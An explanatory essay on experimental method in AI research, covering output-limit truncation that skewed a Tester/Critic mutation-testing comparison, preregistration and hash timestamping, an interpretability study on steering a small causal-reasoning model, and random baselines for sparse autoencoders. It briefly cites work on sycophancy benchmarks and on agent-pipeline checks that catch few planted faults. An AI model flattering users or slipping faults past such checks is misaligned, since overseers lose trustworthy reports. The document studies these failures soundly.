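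In both rounds on the packaging module, the same-family Critic's reply stopped at exactly 16,000 tokens. The software rejected the unfinished files, credited them with no kills and logged reasons that sounded unrelated to length. The loop ended after two rounds without a kill. The software accepted the cross-family Critic's shorter replies, and that loop killed 32 mutants that the same-family loop had missed. Truncation also spoiled the same-family run on another module, attrition-risk-ml, where the gap was 185 mutants.

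McNemar's test made these gaps look overwhelming. It ignores the mutants on which two arms agree and checks whether the rest split evenly. The arms disagreed on 217 mutants, and the cross-family loop had killed all of them. If each were a fair coin toss, the probability of a split this lopsided in either direction would be 2 × 0.5^217, or 9.5 × 10^-66. The arithmetic is correct, but a low p-value is evidence only against chance, and an output limit that keeps deleting one Critic's work also produces a lopsided split.

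Otterson invalidated four runs and repeated them with a higher limit. On packaging, the same-family loop now killed 68 of 69 mutants, as many as the cross-family loop. On attrition-risk-ml, four new attempts failed because the software locked up, and Otterson recorded the result as missing under a stopping rule written before the last attempt. The corrected counts were as follows.

| Module | Mutants to kill | One-shot | Same-family loop | Cross-family loop |
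|---|---|---|---|---|
| graph-guard | 22 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| rag-guard | 25 | 21 | 25 | 25 |
| packaging | 69 | 36 | 68 | 68 |
| idna | 187 | 123 | 187 | 187 |
| attrition-risk-ml | 255 | 62 | missing | 254 |

The two loops now disagreed on only five mutants, all on graph-guard and all in favour of the cross-family loop. That gives p = 2 × 0.5^5 = 0.0625, so the second hypothesis failed. Five disagreements can't give a lower p-value, so it would have failed however they were split. On the other three modules, both loops had killed all the mutants or all but one, which left no room for a difference. The cross-family Critic may still be better, but this experiment could not detect it.

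The evidence that the output limit was responsible is strong for packaging, where two replies in a row ended at exactly the limit, though the repeat is a single new run and luck may have contributed. The evidence is less complete for attrition-risk-ml, which supplied 185 of the 217 disagreements (85%). That module dropped out without a valid repeat, so nobody knows how large its gap would have been.

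The same fault had weakened the evidence for the first hypothesis. Before the repair, the same-family loop killed 79 mutants that one-shot testing missed, and one-shot testing killed 5 that the loop missed. After the repair, those counts were 105 and 0. On graph-guard, one accepted reply of more than 30,000 tokens, which the old limit would have cut in half, killed five mutants.

Giving both models the same limit would not have made the comparison fair, because models differ in how much they write. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave several models 2,048 tokens each for mathematics problems. The Qwen models ran out of tokens before giving a final answer in 49 of 450 cases, and the DeepSeek models did so in 5 of 300. With 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek models always finished. In *LatentMD* (2026), a limit of 7,168 tokens truncated about 12% of replies from Gemini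 2.5 Flash and none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. An evaluator who scores truncated replies as wrong can therefore rank models partly by how briefly they write. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the limit cut off 65% of replies on a standard knowledge test and 57% on a medical test. The AI judge typically gave these truncated replies low scores, which made questions look harder than they were.

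### Why the safeguards missed it

Otterson's software already had several safeguards. One was a positive control, which confirmed that the software was picking up newly written tests by adding a probe test that had to kill a mutant. Others ran the whole procedure without calling a model. Otterson also found and fixed a crash that made every mutant appear to survive and a configuration error that kept new tests from running. These faults invalidated several paid runs. Of the $11.05 in logged charges for the first experiment, only $4.23 paid for runs that counted.

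The truncation got past all of this because it caused no crash. Rejected files are normal in such an experiment, and each rejection came with a plausible reason. The reviewer, from outside the model family that had produced the analysis, read the finished results and asked why these particular rounds kept failing. An auditor could have asked a similar question before launch by comparing the settings the software sent to the two developers. It would also have been easy to run a positive control for this fault by feeding the software one very long, valid test file and checking whether it came through intact.

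In the repaired software, the request and a new check read the limit from the same place. If a reply reaches the limit, the software records it as truncated, charges its real cost, credits no kills and keeps the unfinished text. It does not retry, since that would cost money and probably hit the limit again. A truncated reply from the Tester makes the whole run count as missing, while one from the Critic loses only that round. Engineers call this design "failing closed", which means that a component gives no result when it cannot do its job. Zhu and Zhang recommend the same rule after two of their own data-collection windows had to stop early, each because a guard let through input that it did not recognise.

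The check works only for the first developer's model. The software sets no limit for the second developer's model, though that developer's servers might. Otterson found no sign of truncation in the second model's replies, and all the accepted ones were far shorter than any plausible limit. *LatentMD* uses a more general check, the "finish reason" that a provider returns with each reply, which shows whether the model stopped by itself or ran out of tokens. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding models, reports how many replies in each arm hit the limit, which would have exposed Otterson's problem immediately.

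Raising the limit on reply length does not always help. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) multiplies each model's truncation rate by the difference in pass rate between its truncated and complete replies, and flags any case where the product reaches 4 percentage points. It flagged one case, at 10 points, in which the model had fallen into a loop of stacked accent marks. A higher limit would only have produced more of them. An auditor has to read some of the truncated replies before attributing the problem to the limit.

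### Each arm had drawn its own initial suite

The first complete draft of the manuscript attributed the 105-to-0 result to the Critic. A model from another family reviewed the draft and noticed that the arms had not started from the same tests. The Tester had written a new initial suite in each arm, and the same model given the same prompt writes a different suite every time, so the loop might have started with better tests.

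In five attempts on one module, the Tester's initial suites killed 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 mutants. If one-shot testing had happened to get the suite with 50 kills and the loop the one with 168, the loop would have finished at least 118 kills ahead, more than the entire pooled difference of 105, even if the Critic added nothing.

This module was almost certainly attrition-risk-ml, whose same-family loop Otterson attempted five times and which contributes nothing to the 105. Results on the other modules varied less. Five later draws killed between 29 and 45 of the 69 mutants on packaging, between 127 and 132 of the 187 on idna, and 12 of 22 every time on graph-guard. Luck could therefore explain perhaps half of the 32-kill gap on packaging, but very little of the 64-kill gap on idna. The Critic probably did help, but how much was unknown, and Otterson did not have these later draws at the time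 of the review.

The p-value for the 105-to-0 split, 4.9 × 10^-32, did not show that anything was wrong. It was calculated as if every mutant were independent, although the mutants come from only four pairs of runs. All four pairs favoured the loop, so a simple sign test on the pairs gives p = 2 × 0.5^4 = 0.125.

Researchers in this field often compare single runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tasks and tools, and calls reruns "the missing control". With 45 tasks, an experimenter would detect a 12-percentage-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time, and many published gains are smaller.

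Reviewers from the first model's own family had also read the draft and missed the confound. This is one case, but in *Sabot*, Otterson (writing as Jott2121) found that the checks built into AI agent pipelines caught a median of only 16.7% of planted faults. Some research programmes now routinely use an outside reviewer. For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a model from a different vendor reviewed every report, with access to the raw records and instructions to rerun the analysis and check each sentence. That reviewer was also one of the models being compared, so the paper says readers should treat the rankings that involve it as self-assessed.

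### A shared starting point

Experiment 2 removed the confound by starting all three conditions from the same state. The Tester wrote a suite once, the software recorded which mutants survived it, and Otterson froze both. The run then continued separately with no Critic, with the same-family Critic and with the cross-family Critic, so any difference between the three had to arise after the initial suite. Otterson repeated this five times on each of four modules, with a new suite each time, for 20 replicates in all. Otterson left out attrition-risk-ml because of its lock-ups and its extreme starting point, since its existing tests killed none of the 255 mutants.

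The main measure was the share of surviving mutants that a Critic killed. If 40 mutants survive the frozen suite and the Critic kills 30 of them, its score is 75%. New tests can only add kills, so the score cannot be negative, and the experiment measured how large it was.

| Module | Survivors killed by the same-family Critic | Cross-family Critic's lead |
|---|---|---|
| graph-guard | 50% | 44.0 points |
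| idna | 99% | 1.1 points |
| packaging | 77% | 19.5 points |
| rag-guard | 87% | 6.7 points |
| Mean of the four | 78% (interval 59.2% to 93.5%) | 17.8 points (interval 3.9 to 34.7) |

The 78% is a causal estimate, which the first experiment could not provide, but it applies only to these modules and models. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the four modules at random and recalculates the mean. Four modules are very few for this method, and Otterson warns that the intervals' coverage is unreliable here.

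The cross-family Critic's lead should be interpreted cautiously, because truncation happened again. The same-family Critic hit the new 32,000-token limit three times. Two of the truncated replies were on graph-guard and had little visible effect. The third was on packaging. In that replicate, the same-family Critic's first reply broke a formatting rule and its second was cut off at the limit, so it killed nothing, while the cross-family Critic killed 39 of the 40 survivors. Across all 20 replicates, the cross-family Critic had 66 more kills, and 39 of those 66 came from this replicate.

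This time the software recorded the truncation correctly, so readers can calculate the result with and without the affected replicate. Excluding it reduces the lead from 17.8 to 12.9 points. A stricter bootstrap, which also resamples the replicates within each module, then gives an interval of 0.4 to 34.5 points.

Whether to include the truncated replicate depends on the question. A company choosing between two Critics should count it, since a Critic that runs out of tokens is no use to the company. Someone asking which model is better at finding weak tests should probably leave it out. Otterson's plan specified in advance the analysis that includes the replicate, and offers the analysis without it as exploratory. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports two scores to handle a similar problem, in which 58 runs reached their time limit with files already on disk. The main score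 gives those runs zero, and the second grades their files.

Graph-guard gives better evidence of a difference in ability. The software accepted 16 of the same-family Critic's 18 replies on Graph-guard, but this Critic killed only 5 of the 10 surviving mutants in every replicate. The cross-family Critic killed all 10 in four replicates and 7 in the fifth. The mutants that the same-family Critic missed involved numerical tolerances. The result still compares just two models, each with its own provider and settings, so it is weak evidence about whether a Critic from another family is better in general.

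### A false result that broke no rule

Otterson had fixed the second hypothesis, the statistic and the threshold in advance. The result of 9.5 × 10^-66 came from real runs and was in the predicted direction, and publishing it would not have broken any preregistration rule.

Preregistration limits the choices that researchers can make after they see the data. Maziarz grants that it makes p-hacking harder and reduces publication bias to some extent. Otterson's false result involved neither problem. The output limit was part of the planned procedure, so software that followed the plan faithfully would consistently cut off the same Critic. Even with a frozen plan, someone still has to check that the instrument works.

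Gringras (2026) publicly registered *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a large study of AI safety benchmarks that included questions meant to measure sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. The questions turned out not to test a safety property. Gringras added a proper sycophancy benchmark in a disclosed addendum and kept the old questions as a control on factual recall. The study also found that scoring refusals with a simple keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

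Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Patching the Protocol* that the standard model of preregistration assumes researchers freeze a plan and then carry it out, and has no terms for a plan whose software is defective. They sort such defects by how easily someone will notice them. A crash stops the run. Impossible settings produce strange results, which are noticeable if anyone looks. In one of their own experiments, paying 20 simulated workers enough to take part would have cost at least 60 units, but the budget was 50. Silent measurement errors are the most dangerous because they produce a full set of plausible numbers. In another experiment, scoring one candidate altered the data used to score the next, and every candidate received the same score. They noticed this in a trial run.

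When a defect is found after data collection has started, Chen and colleagues ask for a check that readers can rerun to confirm that the existing data are unaffected. They could supply one when a crash interrupted a study after 37 pairs of test cases, because all 37 were still valid. In Otterson's case, the fault had damaged data that already counted, so the only remedy was to discard those runs and collect new ones.

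The preregistration did help after the fault was found. It required Otterson to apply the original threshold to the corrected data, and the p-value of 0.0625 did not meet it. Without a fixed threshold, a researcher could easily have called the result suggestive support, because all five disagreements were in the predicted direction.

### Do late reviews invite selective reanalysis?

Researchers who review an experiment after seeing its results can cheat or fool themselves. They can check only the unwelcome results, which blind analysis guards against in physics, or keep repairing the software until they like the outcome. Otterson's repair of the first experiment is open to this suspicion because the decisions to raise the limit and invalidate four runs came after the results.

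The repair eliminated a striking result that favoured Otterson's own hypothesis, which is some evidence of good faith. But the direction of a correction is only weak evidence about the motives behind it. This one also strengthened the other hypothesis, and Otterson still had something to publish because the artifact became the paper's main finding.

Experiment 2 is a better answer because Otterson published its protocol in a public repository before the software to run it existed and before paying for any run. The protocol specified which estimates to report and the random seed for the bootstrap. It set no threshold for judging the comparison between the two Critics, so there was none to reach by rerunning the experiment.

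Rubin's objection to plans that permit deviations is a fair criticism of the first experiment, whose protocol went through ten numbered amendments and a change to a prompt. The second experiment's plan also specified how to respond to problems, and those responses did not depend on which Critic was ahead. The software used them twice. In one replicate, a mutant that had survived a frozen suite died when the software repeated the measurement, because one of the tests gave inconsistent results, so the software discarded and replaced the whole replicate. In another, an outside timeout killed a run, and the software used the single rerun that the plan allowed.

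Registering the second experiment does not repair the first, whose corrected results are best treated as exploratory. It also does not make the second experiment fully independent. Otterson chose the four modules knowing how they had behaved before, two of them are Otterson's own code, and new runs on the same modules cannot show that the loop works elsewhere. The public repository is also a weaker record than an outside registry, and one replacement suite became public only with the final results. Zhu and Zhang, who also ran registered follow-ups after a disappointing first study, archived the new data separately and never pooled them with the old. Otterson likewise reports the two experiments separately, and says that a confirmatory comparison of the Critics would need more and harder modules, and ideally several models from each developer.

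## An interpretability experiment in which each failed test set the next stage

In *Located but Not Releasable*, published in August 2026, Xining Xun tested the assumption, which underlies much interpretability research, that once researchers find where a network holds a piece of knowledge, they can make the network act on it. Xun located the knowledge in a small language model but failed in two attempts to make it determine the model's answers. The experiment ran in stages, and each failure shaped the next test.

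### A model that follows misleading correlations

The model is a transformer, like current language models, but it has only 25.7 million parameters and a vocabulary of 41 symbols. Xun trained it on artificial worlds, each a set of variables linked by equations. For each world, the model receives some records and must predict the value of one variable, Y, after someone sets another variable, X, to a given value.

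Hidden confounders make this difficult. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, patients who take it may do worse on average than those who don't, even if the drug helps. Similarly, in Xun's trap worlds, X and Y are negatively correlated even though raising X raises Y.

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) had described the model's behaviour a month earlier. The model's training prompts mixed four observational records, which show what happened when nobody interfered, with two interventional records, which show what happened after someone set X. On 50 trap worlds, the model got the direction of the effect right in 18 and backwards in 19, and its response was almost flat in 13. Doubling the number of interventional records left these counts unchanged. But when Xun erased the observational records from the prompt, without retraining the model, the model got the direction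 right in 7 of 9 worlds.

The model's knowledge is a learned ability to work out an effect from interventional records, not a set of stored facts about each world. This knowledge is present but unused because observational records in the same prompt suppress it.

### The release rate

Xun asks the model for Y at a low and a high value of X and calculates the slope of its answers:

Δ = (answer at high X − answer at low X) / (high X − low X)

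Each world supplies three slopes. Δ_same is the slope with the misleading records in place, Δ_zero is the slope with those records zeroed, and Δ_p is the slope under the intervention that Xun wants to test. The release rate is

R = (Δ_p − Δ_same) / (Δ_zero − Δ_same)

In an invented example, suppose the slope is −0.3 with the misleading records and +0.5 with the records zeroed, and an intervention raises it to +0.3. Then R = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the intervention raises the slope three quarters as much as zeroing the records does. An R of 1 does not guarantee a correct answer, because the model can still be wrong when the records are zeroed.

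Xun excludes a world from the release rates if the denominator is below 0.05 in absolute value. With a denominator of 0.05, an error of 0.02 in Δ_p would change R by 0.4.

### Claims written before the results

The plan that Xun hashed before each stage also specified the sentence to publish for each possible outcome. If the full method failed, for example, the paper had to state that "behavior-level release is not achieved at this resolution with this method". Fixing the wording in advance makes it hard to present a failure as a partial success.

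Medical researchers have used a related method. *Statistical analysis plan for the 5-year and 10-year follow-up assessments* (Sihvonen, Kalske and colleagues, 2020) describes how a statistician in a knee surgery trial will show the writing committee results for "group A" and "group B". The committee must agree in writing on how to interpret the results under either assignment before it learns which group had the real operation. In *Ambulatory Care vs Overnight Hospitalization After Anterior Surgery for Cervical Radiculopathy*, a trial of hospital stays after neck surgery, the committee agreed before follow-up was complete on how it would interpret the results. This is closer to what Xun did.

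Xun added the last stage of the decision tree after the previous stage had failed, but before collecting any data for it. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged neural networks, also revised its tree after one gate, adding a rule for stable reversals. It left the earlier verdict unchanged and froze the new rule before the next experiment. Revising a tree this way is a reasonable way to learn from a failure, provided that readers can see which branches were added later.

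| Stage | Required | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable worlds | At least 25 of 50 | 11 | Look for a better site among the observational records |
| Similar representations | At least 0.7 | 0.061 to 0.068 | Give up on transferring one readout between types of evidence |
| Transfer of a classifier | AUC above a fixed floor | Worst case 0.366 | Intervene on the activations instead |
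| Localization | Both advantages above zero, R at least 0.5 | 0.563 and 0.854, R = 0.889 | Build the full method |
| Full method with detector | Intercept at most 0.08, plus four other criteria | 0.382 | Remove the detector |
| Method without detector | Intercept at most 0.08 | 0.264 | Cancel the planned follow-up |

### Three early failures

The first gate tested whether signals inside the model were linked to its behaviour in enough worlds. In 39 of the 50, zeroing the records changed the slope by less than 0.05, so Xun could not calculate a release rate. The other 11 still provided a useful hint, because interventions on the activations at the observational records had average release rates of about 0.8, compared with 0.19 to 0.33 for interventions elsewhere in the prompt.

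For the second gate, Xun compared activations on confounded worlds with those on their observational counterparts, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The threshold of 0.7 was a poor choice because even activations from within a single family of worlds averaged only 0.431 and would often have failed. A fairer threshold would not have changed the verdict, because the observed scores of 0.061 to 0.068 are also far below 0.144, the bottom of the reference interval.

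The third gate tested a classifier Xun had trained on the activations. It separated families of worlds with an AUC of 0.962, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. On worlds whose scale differed from the training worlds, the AUC fell to 0.366, worse than guessing. On worlds adapted from CLadder, a public benchmark of causal reasoning, it was between 0.022 and 0.292, so the classifier ranked those worlds mostly backwards. This was an early warning about the detector Xun built later.

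### Localization succeeds

Xun then looked for where in the model the misleading records begin to determine the output. A transformer keeps a row of activations for each token of the prompt and updates every row at each layer. Xun ran the model twice on the same world, once with the misleading records and once with them zeroed, and copied some rows from the second run into the first.

Screening 608 worlds yielded 48 that met the eligibility rules, above the required minimum of 40. Transplanting the rows of the observational records in layers 2 and 3 gave an average release rate of 0.889. The advantage over transplanting other rows was 0.563 in layers 2 and 3 and 0.854 in layers 3 to 5, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

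The high release rate is not very surprising, because replacing these rows early in the network keeps later layers from reading the records, which is almost the same as zeroing them. But it does show that the other rows have absorbed little of the misleading evidence by that point. Xun's July experiments also suggest that the site is broad. Transplants of the observational rows worked at every layer except the last, which located the effect in that part of the prompt, but a search for a small set of responsible components failed.

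### The detector that never fired

The transplant needs a second run with the misleading records zeroed, and a practical method must also avoid changing sound answers. Xun therefore built a detector to decide when to intervene. Whenever it fired, the software would add a fixed direction to the activations at the located site. This direction was the average difference, across calibration worlds, between activations with the records zeroed and with the records in place.

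To judge the result, Xun fitted a line across the 50 confounded test worlds:

slope of the model's answers = a × true effect + b

A perfect model would have a = 1 and b = 0. Without any intervention, the intercept b was 0.382, so in a world where X has no effect, the fitted line predicts that the model's answer for Y rises by 0.382 when X rises by 1. The plan required an intercept of at most 0.08.

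The intercept stayed at 0.382 because the detector fired on none of the 2,400 generations from these worlds. It fired on 6.9% to 7.3% of generations from ordinary worlds, where the model needed no help and the plan allowed at most 2%. During calibration, the detector had raised no false alarms on the ordinary worlds in its validation set, but that set contained only eight worlds of all kinds, far too few to establish a rate below 2%.

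Xun at first misread the failure, logging that the injection had disturbed the model's behaviour without benefit. Xun corrected this after inspecting the individual generations and finding that no injection had taken place. The summary statistics already contained a clue, since no world had changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. One of the five criteria required a to stay stable, and it passed because, with no injection, a had changed by exactly zero. Xun now recommends that researchers who use a detector always report how often it fires on the cases that need it.

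### Removing the detector

Two explanations remained. The injection may have worked and only the detector was at fault, or the injection may have been too weak to help even when it ran. Both predict the same 2,400 unchanged generations, so further analysis of those data could not have distinguished between them.

Xun therefore removed the detector and injected a direction into every prompt. If the detector had been the only problem, the intercept should have fallen to 0.08 or less. This time the software calculated a new direction for each prompt, with the old fixed direction as a comparison, but the choice made almost no difference.

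| | No injection | Half dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept b | 0.382 | 0.311 | 0.264 |
| Coefficient a | 0.824 | 0.677 | 0.572 |

The injection was therefore insufficient by the study's standard, however good the detector was. Under the frozen rules, this result cancelled a planned follow-up experiment. The last stage took 0.15 of the project's 4.22 hours of GPU time. If Xun had run it before building the detector, the failure would have shown that even a perfect detector could not make this method work.

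The injection may have had less effect than the transplant because it preserves the differences between rows. The transplant replaces each row with its counterpart from the zeroed run, while the injection adds the same direction to every row, which shifts only their average. If the misleading correlation is stored in the differences between rows, the injection leaves much of it in place.

The injection may not have corrected anything. At full dose, a and b both fell by about 31%, as they would if the intervention had weakened all the model's responses. Among the 27 worlds in which raising X lowers Y, the number with the wrong sign fell from 25 to 21. But in the paired comparison, one world changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, so there was no net gain in correct answers. The drop of four probably came from responses that became too flat to count as errors.

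A random direction of the same length would be a useful comparison, although comparison directions in steering studies can be flawed. If the random direction also reduced a and b by about 31%, Xun's direction would have no special effect.

The pre-written conclusion for this outcome went further than the data supported. It called the whole family of linear interventions at this site "bounded", and the paper describes the intercept as reaching a plateau. But Xun tested only two doses, and the intercept was still falling at the higher one. If a and b kept shrinking at the same rate, the intercept would reach 0.08 at a dose of about 4. At that dose a would be about 0.17 and the model would barely respond to X, so the practical conclusion may well be right.

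### A target that may have been out of reach

The threshold of 0.08 has a deeper problem. In the August study, Xun interprets the intercept as a pull towards the misleading observational answer, but the July study suggests another cause. The July study tested the same model on 50 worlds adapted from CLadder, and the model gave the wrong sign in 25 of the 27 worlds with a negative effect. The August test set also has 50 worlds, 27 with a negative effect, and the model again made 25 sign errors, so the two sets are almost certainly the same.

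In July, Xun attributed these errors to the training data. Raising X had raised Y in every training world, and the model had learned to answer that raising X always raises Y. A second model, trained only on interventional records, tended to give the same answer, with an intercept of 0.233. Retraining with effects of both signs left the intercept at about 0.21 on the CLadder worlds.

Zeroing the observational records would not remove such a habit, so even an injection that perfectly imitated zeroing might leave an intercept well above 0.08. Zeroing also had hardly any effect in 39 of the first gate's 50 worlds. If the final test worlds behave the same way, no intervention modelled on zeroing could have corrected most of them.

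A positive control would have settled the question. Xun could have measured the intercept on the 50 test worlds with the records zeroed, or with the full transplant. The software already ran the model on zeroed records to calculate each injection, so this would have taken little extra work. An intercept above 0.08 would have shown that the target was unsuitable. The paper reports no such figure. Without it, the successful and failed stages are hard to compare, because localization used the release rate on 48 specially selected worlds, while the later stages used the intercept on 50 others.

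### Evidence from larger models

Other studies do support the claim that finding a signal is different from controlling it. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied cases in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. In five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, they traced most of these decisions to the last quarter of the network. Subtracting a "sign direction" from the activations reversed 13 of 14 held-out errors on integration problems in Llama 3.3 70B, but almost none in Phi-4, where the decision was just as well localized. Phi-4 wrote the sign redundantly across about 15 layers, and its margin over the opposite sign was much larger. Random directions had no effect, so the successes were specific to the chosen direction.

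The gap also depends on the behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone and Ettorre, 2026) found that one direction could both detect and change the format of a model's output. However, a direction that perfectly separated real from invented entities was about 83° from the direction that made the model refuse to answer. Alignment was similarly weak in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. These results make Xun's conclusion more plausible, but they don't fix the test behind it.

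### Rules without a separate auditor

Most of the auditing came from Xun's frozen rules, which prevented Xun from moving the threshold after the detector failed or launching the follow-up anyway. But the rules could not show that a threshold was badly chosen or that the intercept might measure something else. An auditor who read both of Xun's papers before the last stage could have noticed the matching 25 errors in 27 worlds and asked for the missing control.

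A language model checked the paper's claims adversarially against the data. However, it also helped write the paper and the evaluation code, so it was not separate from the team that produced the result. Xun recomputed the final statistics from the stored records and got the same values, but this checks only the arithmetic.

At least one inconsistency survived these checks. According to the abstract, the detector fired on none of the calibration worlds that needed intervention, but according to the main text, it caught half. The difference matters because a detector that caught none would have been visibly useless before the main test.

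### What a hash can prove about dates

Xun's hashes are meant to show that the criteria came before the data. But as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes, a hash does not show when someone computed it. A researcher could see the results, write suitable criteria and hash them afterwards, and an outsider could not tell. Nothing suggests that Xun did this, but readers have to trust Xun's log. Xun describes the archive as released but gives no address for it.

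Xun also used MD5, an old hash function that is unsafe for this purpose. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) demonstrated the problem in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*. They published one MD5 hash as their "prediction", then revealed that they had prepared twelve documents with that same hash, each naming a different winner. A dishonest researcher could prepare several plans this way and later reveal the one that fits the results. A modern function such as SHA-256 prevents this but still does not show when the plan was written.

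That requires a record that researchers do not control. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes of its study files with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, at four milestones. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, anchored hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, which shows that a file existed by a certain date. For three of Gracia's steps, the Bitcoin record came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the order of events rests on Gracia's own logs. The anchor has to come before the run because a later deposit cannot prove when someone wrote a document, as *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) acknowledges.

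Even with an early timestamp, a researcher could have run the experiment in private before registering the plan. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, reduced this risk by using a public source of random numbers. An outside authority timestamped Panossian's plan, which specified a random number that the US standards agency NIST would publish later. NIST published the number 1 hour and 54 minutes after the timestamp, and it determined which of two formats each prompt received. Nobody could have fitted the analysis to that assignment in advance. Xun could use a similar number to generate new test worlds after freezing the criteria.

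Panossian acknowledges that this cannot rule out undisclosed requests to the models outside the official run. The study found no support for either of its hypotheses, but it also had no positive control, so readers cannot tell whether its instrument would have detected an effect of the expected size.

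## Random baselines for interpretability results, and a baseline that was itself flawed

A null baseline shows whether an instrument reports effects where there are none. In a famous example from 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis methods of the time, they found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted emotional situations.

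The methods failed because they did not correct for multiple comparisons. A scan measures thousands of small volumes of brain, and each one gets its own statistical test. Tests with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about ten of 10,000 volumes that contained only noise.

### Structure in an untrained network

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, apply this lesson to neural networks. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. Several of the main patterns of variation in its activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

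The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but random weights still preserve some information about the input words, and those words indicate sentiment. The probe therefore detected information that was present in the activations, but this did not show that the network had learned to represent sentiment. If a method also finds such evidence in an untrained network, its results on a trained one can support that conclusion only if the trained network scores clearly higher.

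Méloux and colleagues recommend testing for this difference by running the same method on the trained network and on copies with random weights. For probes, the test eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Méloux and colleagues call the test a very low bar. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well, and a random baseline does not help researchers choose between them.

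### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the recent argument about random baselines concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A single number in a network's activations usually reflects many unrelated concepts at once. An SAE rewrites the whole list of activations for one token, x, as a sum of a few learned directions:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and its coefficient z is zero unless the feature is active. The SAE's encoder computes the coefficients from x, and its decoder is the list of directions. In one typical case, x contains 2,304 numbers and the SAE has 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active on any token. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, and edit the model by changing the feature's coefficient.

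In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. The features were about as interpretable as those from trained models, and the usual quality scores were similar. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers who work on SAEs accepted the result but attributed it partly to the automated pipeline that describes and scores the features. The paper's revised title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fits this reading because it makes a claim about the metrics.

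### Three partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They built three baselines:

- The Frozen Decoder has random feature directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which learns when to use each direction.
- The Frozen Encoder has random, fixed encoder weights, so chance decides which tokens activate a feature. Training adjusts only the directions.
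- The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random directions and lets each one turn by at most 37°, which keeps its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or more. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The motivation for the Soft-Frozen Decoder comes from ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already reproduced 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

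The paper compared the baselines with fully trained SAEs on three standard measures. To measure interpretability, GPT-4o-mini describes a feature from up to 15 texts that strongly activate it, and a second copy uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the feature. Guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing tests whether the single best feature can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language of Paris.

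The headline scores for random SAEs are 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for sparse probing, and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72, and 0.72 for trained SAEs. But no single random baseline achieved all three of the random scores. The table gives the results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
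| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder, which does badly at editing. The editing score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. Consistent with this, a failed baseline on Llama-3-8B that reproduced none of the variance and probed at chance still scored 0.485 for editing. The trained SAE in the table scores 0.22 above the 0.5 level, while the Frozen Decoder scores only 0.05 above it.

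The same floor weakens the evidence from a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama. Every SAE there, whether trained or partly random, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on editing, so these ties mainly show that the trained SAEs could hardly edit anything either.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder matches the trained SAE at editing, but its directions are not fully random, because training can partly determine them. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random start lying within 37° of a given true feature is below 1 in 10^315. This rules out close matches but not partial ones. They also ran a stricter version with a minimum cosine of 0.95, which limits the cosine with the learned direction to about 0.31. It still scored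 0.68 for editing and 0.64 for probing, so partial learning can explain only some of the baseline's success.

The baselines did not fully match the trained SAEs. Across all settings, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs each. But the gaps were often small, and a researcher who saw only a baseline's probing score of 0.69 could easily mistake its features for learned ones. Part of the reason is the same problem as in the salmon study. The evaluator picks the best of tens of thousands of features for each concept, and some of them will correlate with the concept by chance.

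### Good reconstruction from wrong features

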